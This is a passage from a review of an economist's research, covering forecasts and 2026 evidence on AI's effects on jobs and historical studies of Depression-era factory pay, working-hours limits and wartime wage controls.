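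Poor countries face a different danger. Most countries that became rich moved workers from farms into factories and later into services. If robots do the factory work, the manufacturing stage may disappear, which could leave a country with a large population in subsistence farming. Governments could once use tariffs to keep out foreign goods while local industries grew, but few are able to block the internet.

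Vickers and Ziebarth advise these countries to build governments that can act flexibly and that people trust not to abuse their power. They admit they have no idea how to do this, since it took rich countries centuries. Their one concrete suggestion is that poor countries should be wary of trade deals that commit them to strict patent and copyright rules. During the First World War the United States let its own firms use enemy-owned patents, and by one estimate this raised chemical invention by at least 20 per cent. Vickers and Ziebarth even raise the possibility of expropriating some Western intellectual property, as Parliament had overridden the rights of some landowners. That is a bold idea for a UN paper, and it is hard to reconcile with the advice about trust, because foreign investors who see a government take patents may worry that it will take their factories too.

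### The labour market in 2026

Economists now have the first serious data for testing the forecasts of 2015 and 2019. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over. They compared employment in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, with employment in June 2026.

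They found no widespread loss of jobs. Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If each category had started with 100 young workers, the first would now have 89, which is 19 per cent fewer than the 110 in the second. This 19 per cent gap is the paper's headline figure. The gap comes mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and it appears more where people use AI to automate tasks than where AI assists the worker.

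Vickers and his co-authors predicted that there would be no mass unemployment, and so far there has been none, though only seven years have passed in a forecast that covers several decades. The gap for young workers fits their warnings about painful transitions. However, their study of Victorian crime found that industrialisation hurt older artisans with outdated skills, whereas in 2026 newcomers seem to be struggling. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI is good at knowledge that people have written down, which is most of what recent graduates can offer employers, and worse at what people learn from years on the job. Young people at least have more time to change careers than the older artisans had.

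It is not certain that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues account for the education levels of occupations, some of it began before ChatGPT, and it is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP sample. But it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, so expensive credit is a less likely explanation. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and say they have not estimated a causal effect.

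Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, instead used the national household survey and found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but were not looking for one. Both results can be true, because a graduate who fails to get a programming job and takes one in a warehouse is missing from the count of young programmers but is not counted as unemployed. That graduate may well be worse off, but neither the payroll gap nor the unemployment rate measures how much.

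Vickers and Ziebarth relied most on the claim that new products will bring new jobs, which is also the hardest to test. The main ADP sample follows firms that existed throughout the period, so it leaves out start-ups, where many such jobs might appear. The gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues let firms enter and leave the sample, but they caution that ADP's clients may not fully reflect new businesses. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, cite the 2015 article and show why start-ups matter. As computers spread, firms founded in 1978 or later came to hold 42 per cent of American payroll jobs by 1998. In the industries most open to automation, older firms shrank first and newer ones seem to have added jobs later, so an early count would have shown mostly losses, though the later estimates are imprecise.

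Esposito and Zhang, of the AI company micro1, found that through early 2026 job gains and losses at American workplaces did not differ by exposure to language models. In their model, a sudden jump in AI's efficiency cuts paid hours by 4.6 per cent at once, while the same improvement spread over seven years cuts them by only about a quarter of a per cent before they recover. The data fit the slow path, but Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect on payrolls. It is therefore not yet possible to tell whether the effect is delayed in the way Vickers and Ziebarth described or is simply small.

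These data also cannot be used to test the exception for human-level AI, which may matter more than the forecast. In 2019 it was reasonable to think such systems were a long way off. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite figures showing that AI's score on a set of software engineering problems rose from 4.4 per cent in 2023 to 71.7 per cent in 2024, and the models have improved a great deal since. If they keep improving like this, the paper's own reasoning gives little reason to rely on the historical record.

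### Vickers on AI since 2019

Vickers does not seem to have published an update to the paper. None of his later titles on RePEc is about AI, but the list omits the UN paper and may be missing other work too. The syllabus for his course on American economic history, *ECON 3400* (Vickers 2023), reserves the last two classes of the autumn for "Future Part 1" and "Future Part 2" but gives no details beyond a textbook chapter. Vickers also writes "No ChatGPT!!" in the syllabus's instructions for written analyses of research papers, and repeats the ban under academic integrity. This coursework rule does not show his views on AI policy.

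## Research on wages, hours and firms, 2016 to 2025

Apart from the UN paper, most of what Vickers has published since 2016 is about pay, working hours and businesses in the United States between 1929 and 1950. Much of it uses the factory returns that Vickers and Ziebarth started collecting at Northwestern for their studies of cartels.

### The factory records

Vickers and Ziebarth first released their transcriptions of the returns in August 2018. The data set covers the four surviving census years and twenty-five industries, from steel and cars to matches and linoleum, which together produced about 20 per cent of American manufacturing output. The archive's description lists only twenty-four industries. The missing one is probably cotton goods, which Vickers and Ziebarth include among the twenty-five elsewhere. Each plant has an identifier that links its returns across the years, so researchers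 can see which plants closed and how the survivors changed.

The records are close to complete within each industry, so they work well for comparing plants in the same industry, such as ice. They are less useful for describing American manufacturing as a whole, because the industries were not chosen to represent it. In *Labor Earnings Inequality in Manufacturing During the Great Depression*, Benguria, Vickers and Ziebarth (2020) compared plants in their industries with plants elsewhere and found about the same revenue and slightly fewer workers. The differences in pay and in revenue per worker were larger, though not statistically significant. This is only mildly reassuring, since a comparison based on twenty-five industries can easily miss a real difference. The records also cover a large share of manufacturing in the South, particularly South Carolina and Texas, and much less in the West.

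These gaps matter little for studies of how plants reacted to a bank panic or a new rule, because such studies compare plants within the data. Estimates for the average American factory require more caution.

Firms filled in the forms themselves, and Benguria and colleagues know of no official records that anyone used to check them. Cement is a rare industry where the forms can be tested, because a court case forced cement plants to report their output separately. The two sets of figures nearly agree. Some forms have gone missing, including some from Texas ice plants in 1931.

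### Plants with a common owner, and grocery stores

Because the data include every plant in an industry, researchers can match plants to the firms that owned them. Loualiche, Vickers and Ziebarth (2025) asked in *Firm Networks in the Great Depression* whether trouble in one region reached plants elsewhere through a shared owner.

In a 2018 draft, Loualiche and colleagues gave the example of the Alpha Portland Cement Company, which had nine plants, including one in Illinois and one in Alabama. In July 1931 a banking panic hit Chicago. If the Illinois plant could no longer borrow to pay its workers, the company might send it cash that would otherwise have paid workers in Alabama. The Alabama plant would then lose jobs even if the banks around it were sound.

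In the published article, Loualiche and colleagues found that a plant employed more people when credit eased where its firm had other plants. They concluded that firms played an important part in spreading local shocks across the country. In the 2018 draft, however, they measured local credit by the interest rates that regional Federal Reserve banks charged, and found no strong evidence that changes in credit spread this way. They did find that plants lost workers when demand rose near their sister plants, as if the firm were moving money to where sales were better. The later result may therefore depend on how they measured credit, or on other choices that changed between the versions.

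For *Competition, Productivity, and Survival of Grocery Stores in the Great Depression* (2018), Vickers, Ziebarth and Emek Basker of the US Census Bureau collected almost 1,900 forms that stores in Washington, DC, had filled in for the 1929 Census of Distribution, the first full count of American shops and wholesalers. They added prices and product ranges from a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and used a 1935 business directory to see which stores had survived.

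Chain stores were more productive than independents on average, as their reputation suggested. But the best independents were at least as productive as the best chain stores, so the chains' advantage came largely from having few unproductive stores. Productive stores survived more often, as did stores with low prices and a wide choice of goods. "Combination" stores, which sold both meat and dry goods and were forerunners of the supermarket, did much better than other grocers. The three wrote in their summary for LSE Business Review that belonging to a chain did not guarantee survival, because small chains did worse than single independent stores.

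These results fit the old idea that slumps force the weakest businesses to close. But Washington is an unusual place to test it, because so many of its people worked for the federal government. Without a similar study of a prosperous period, it is also hard to know how many of the weak stores would have closed anyway.

### Earnings inequality, 1929 to 1935

Closures affect measures of inequality too. When a low-paying factory shuts, the pay gap among people who still have jobs can shrink without anyone getting a raise.

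Vickers and Ziebarth studied inequality in factory pay during the Depression with Felipe Benguria, an economist at the University of Kentucky. Their main measure was the interquartile range of earnings per worker, which is the gap between the worker a quarter of the way from the top of the pay ranking and the worker a quarter of the way from the bottom. They expressed the gap in log points, which are hundredths of a natural logarithm. A fall of 10 log points means the ratio between the two workers' pay fell by roughly 10 per cent, for example from 1.40 to about 1.27.

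Benguria and colleagues found that wage inequality fell by 10 log points between 1929 and 1933 but was back at its 1929 level by 1935. Changes in the extra pay for skill and in the differences between regions explain most of the fall and the later rise. In a separate calculation, they added back the plants that had closed, using estimates of what those plants would have paid, and found that closures explained an important part of the fall but hardly any of the rise.

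The census recorded total pay for wage earners and for salaried staff at each plant, so the study treats every wage earner in a plant as earning the plant's average. It therefore misses differences in pay among wage earners in the same plant. It also leaves out people who had lost their jobs, who numbered in the millions in 1933. Pay could have become more equal among those still working while incomes became less equal across the whole population.

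The interquartile range of hourly pay among blue-collar workers, however, was 9 log points smaller in 1935 than in 1929. Hourly pay in the South moved closer to the level in New England, but working weeks also shortened the most in the South, which held back the rise in yearly earnings there. By 1935 the working week was exactly 40 hours at both the 25th and 75th percentiles. The two censuses worded the question about hours differently, but that is unlikely to explain why so many plants reported the same number.

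### Did shorter hours create jobs?

In July 1933, before most industries had their own NRA codes, the Roosevelt administration asked employers to sign the President's Reemployment Agreement. Firms that signed promised to limit the working week, generally to 35 hours, and could display the Blue Eagle emblem. Officials used radio broadcasts and door-to-door visits to urge people to shop only where they saw it. Nearly nine in ten establishments signed within a couple of months, according to the American Economic Association in *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024).

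The administration wanted employers to share out the available work. President Hoover had already encouraged this through committees of industrialists, as Neumann, Taylor and Fishback describe in *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked*. For example, a plant with 100 people working 50 hours a week uses 5,000 hours of labour. If each person worked 40 hours, it would need 125 people to do the same work. But the employer might produce less and hire nobody, especially if hourly pay also went up.

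*Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions* (Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2024) examines how employers responded to the limits, which came suddenly and forced a change only on plants with longer weeks. Fishback, an economic historian at the University of Arizona, and his co-authors studied eight industries, including cotton, steel, cars and ice cream, where the census had asked for both monthly employment and monthly hours. They calculated each plant's average week by dividing its total hours by its number of hourly workers. They applied a limit of 35 hours to cars and manufactured ice and 40 to the other industries, which had negotiated different terms.

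Plants quickly bunched at the new limits. In steel works, the share of plants within two hours of the maximum more than doubled between July and September 1933. Nothing similar happened around July 1935, when the limits did not change, so seasonal changes do not explain the bunching.

Fishback and colleagues then compared the jobs lost at plants above the limit with the jobs gained at plants just below it. Suppose that in July plants above the limit employ 1,000 people and plants near it employ 500. If long-hours plants with 600 workers shorten their work weeks but hire nobody, those 600 jobs move from the first group to the second, and the total stays at 1,500. If those plants also hire 360 people, the first group still loses 600 jobs but the second gains 960, and the total rises to 1,860, an increase of 24 per cent.

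The numbers in this example are invented, but Fishback and colleagues did find a 24 per cent increase between July and August 1933. The gains lasted through October and then gradually faded. Dishonest reporting of hours is unlikely to explain them. Firms that had publicly promised shorter weeks had a reason to understate their hours, but false figures would only move existing jobs across the limit, not add new ones.

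The estimate is probably too high for the economy as a whole, and Fishback and colleagues treat it as an upper bound. In their model, which builds on one by the economist Ben Bernanke, workers care about both weekly pay and hours. Plants that must shorten their workweeks need more workers, so they have to offer better terms. Plants that already had short workweeks must then match those terms, and they hire fewer people. Total employment still rises in the model, but output falls.

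In the model, firms also hire too few people when there is no limit on hours, because attracting one more worker means improving terms for everyone already there. In their online appendix, Fishback and colleagues show that an employment subsidy would fix this better than limiting hours. They also point out that unemployed people in the model are better off than people with jobs. The model is therefore a poor guide to whether work sharing was fair in 1933, when the aim was to help people who badly wanted work.

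A second comparison in the appendix uses monthly figures for 115 sectors and adjusts for industrial production. It gives these estimates for the period before April 1934, when compliance weakened:

| | Estimated change under the agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Working week | 8% shorter |
| Employment | 11% higher |
| Total hours worked | 3% higher, not statistically significant |
| Hourly earnings | 11% higher |
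| Weekly earnings | 1% higher, not statistically significant |

This is close to pure work sharing, with about the same amount of work divided among more people. The 11 per cent figure is probably a better guide to the whole economy than the 24 per cent figure, because it includes many industries that the limit barely affected. However, it does not isolate the effect of hours, because the agreement also raised minimum wages.

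Jason Taylor, who studied the agreement in 2011, got less stable results. Taylor found that the recovery act had a small positive effect on employment without adjustments, and a negative effect of the same size with all of them. One adjustment held hourly pay constant, which Fishback and colleagues preferred not to do because the policy had raised pay. When they tried it, their estimated employment effect grew, so this choice alone cannot explain the disagreement. Taylor also analysed month-to-month changes instead of levels.

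Average weekly earnings held up, but workers in industries with long weeks did worse. Their hourly earnings grew 9.4 per cent faster than those in other industries, which was not enough to make up for the lost hours. Some of the money for new jobs therefore came from the weekly earnings of people who already had jobs. A worker who went from 50 hours to 40 with a 9.4 per cent rise in hourly pay would take home about 12 per cent less each week.

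Many firms were ignoring the 35-hour limit within months, but the old 50- or 60-hour weeks did not come back. Vickers told the AEA that in many industries this was the origin of the 40-hour week, which the Fair Labor Standards Act wrote into law in 1938. Hours and pay also changed little in the months after the Supreme Court struck down the NRA. Fishback and colleagues think the "compliance crisis" was mostly about trade practice rules and much less about labour rules.

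Other limits on hours had less encouraging results. Costa (1998), in *Hours of Work and the Fair Labor Standards Act*, found that the 1938 Act shortened hours in shops and wholesale businesses without increasing employment. The Act required overtime pay for long weeks, and employers partly offset the expense by adjusting basic wages. In France, Cohen-Setton, Hausman and Wieland (2015), in *Supply-Side Policies in the Depression*, found that the 40-hour law of 1936 contributed to stagnant output and rising prices. The French result is compatible with the American one, since employment can rise while output stagnates, but it is a reason to consider the effect on output as well as on jobs.

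Vickers concluded that "employment-sharing experiments can work" and that their downsides may not be severe in the short run. The evidence from 1933 supports this, but the job gains faded after October, so it is hard to say much about the long run.

### Wage controls in the Second World War

Pay in the United States became much more equal during the 1940s, a change economists call the Great Compression. Some credit the National War Labor Board, which controlled wages during the war. In *Can the Great Compression be Explained by Wartime Wage Controls?*, Vickers and Ziebarth (2025) calculated the largest effect the board could have had on pay inequality.

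*The Labor Earnings Distribution During and After World War II* (2024), an earlier draft, describes how the controls worked. From 1943 the board set a "bracket" for each important occupation in a region, often about 10 per cent below the average wage for the job. Employers could raise lower wages up to the bracket. They did not have to cut higher wages, but they could not raise them. With a bracket of 80 cents an hour, a worker on 60 cents could get a raise of up to 20 cents, while a worker on $1.20 could get none.

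Vickers and Ziebarth assumed that by 1945 everyone below the bracket had reached it and nobody above it had received a raise. Real employers surely did less, so the calculation gives an upper bound. In the draft, the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles of pay within the same occupation and region narrows by an average of 34 log points between 1939 and 1945. In census data, it narrows by only 5 log points between 1939 and 1949. Either the controls never had such a large effect or most of it disappeared after the war. Vickers and Ziebarth were cautious about the smaller estimate because up to 30 per cent of the earnings entries in the 1950 census data may be wrong.

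The controls could do little to narrow the gaps between occupations, because the board based each bracket on what that occupation already paid. Black workers and people with less schooling were concentrated in low-paid occupations, so the controls cannot explain much of the narrowing of pay gaps by race or education either. The controls could narrow regional gaps because one bracket often covered several states. For example, stenographers in Texas, Oklahoma and Louisiana had the same bracket, which would have raised pay in Oklahoma, where it was lower. The controls could have closed one sixth of the 1939 earnings gap between states, according to the draft.

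Vickers and Ziebarth can largely rule out wage controls as the reason that pay in different occupations moved closer together, since their upper bound on the effect is small even on assumptions that favour the board. Their upper bound for regions is larger, so they show only that the controls may have mattered there.

### Spain and the railroads

Vickers has also published two articles about Murcia, a city in south-eastern Spain. EconPapers lists a 2019 article on inequality in labour incomes there in the eighteenth century and a 2022 article, "La 'Doña' è Mobile", on the role of women in social mobility. Many studies of mobility compare only sons with their fathers, leaving out mothers and daughters.

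The same list includes a 2016 article, "This Time is Different (?)", about what railroad regulators could learn from "unbundling" in telecommunications. Unbundling policies require network owners to lease parts of their networks to competitors.
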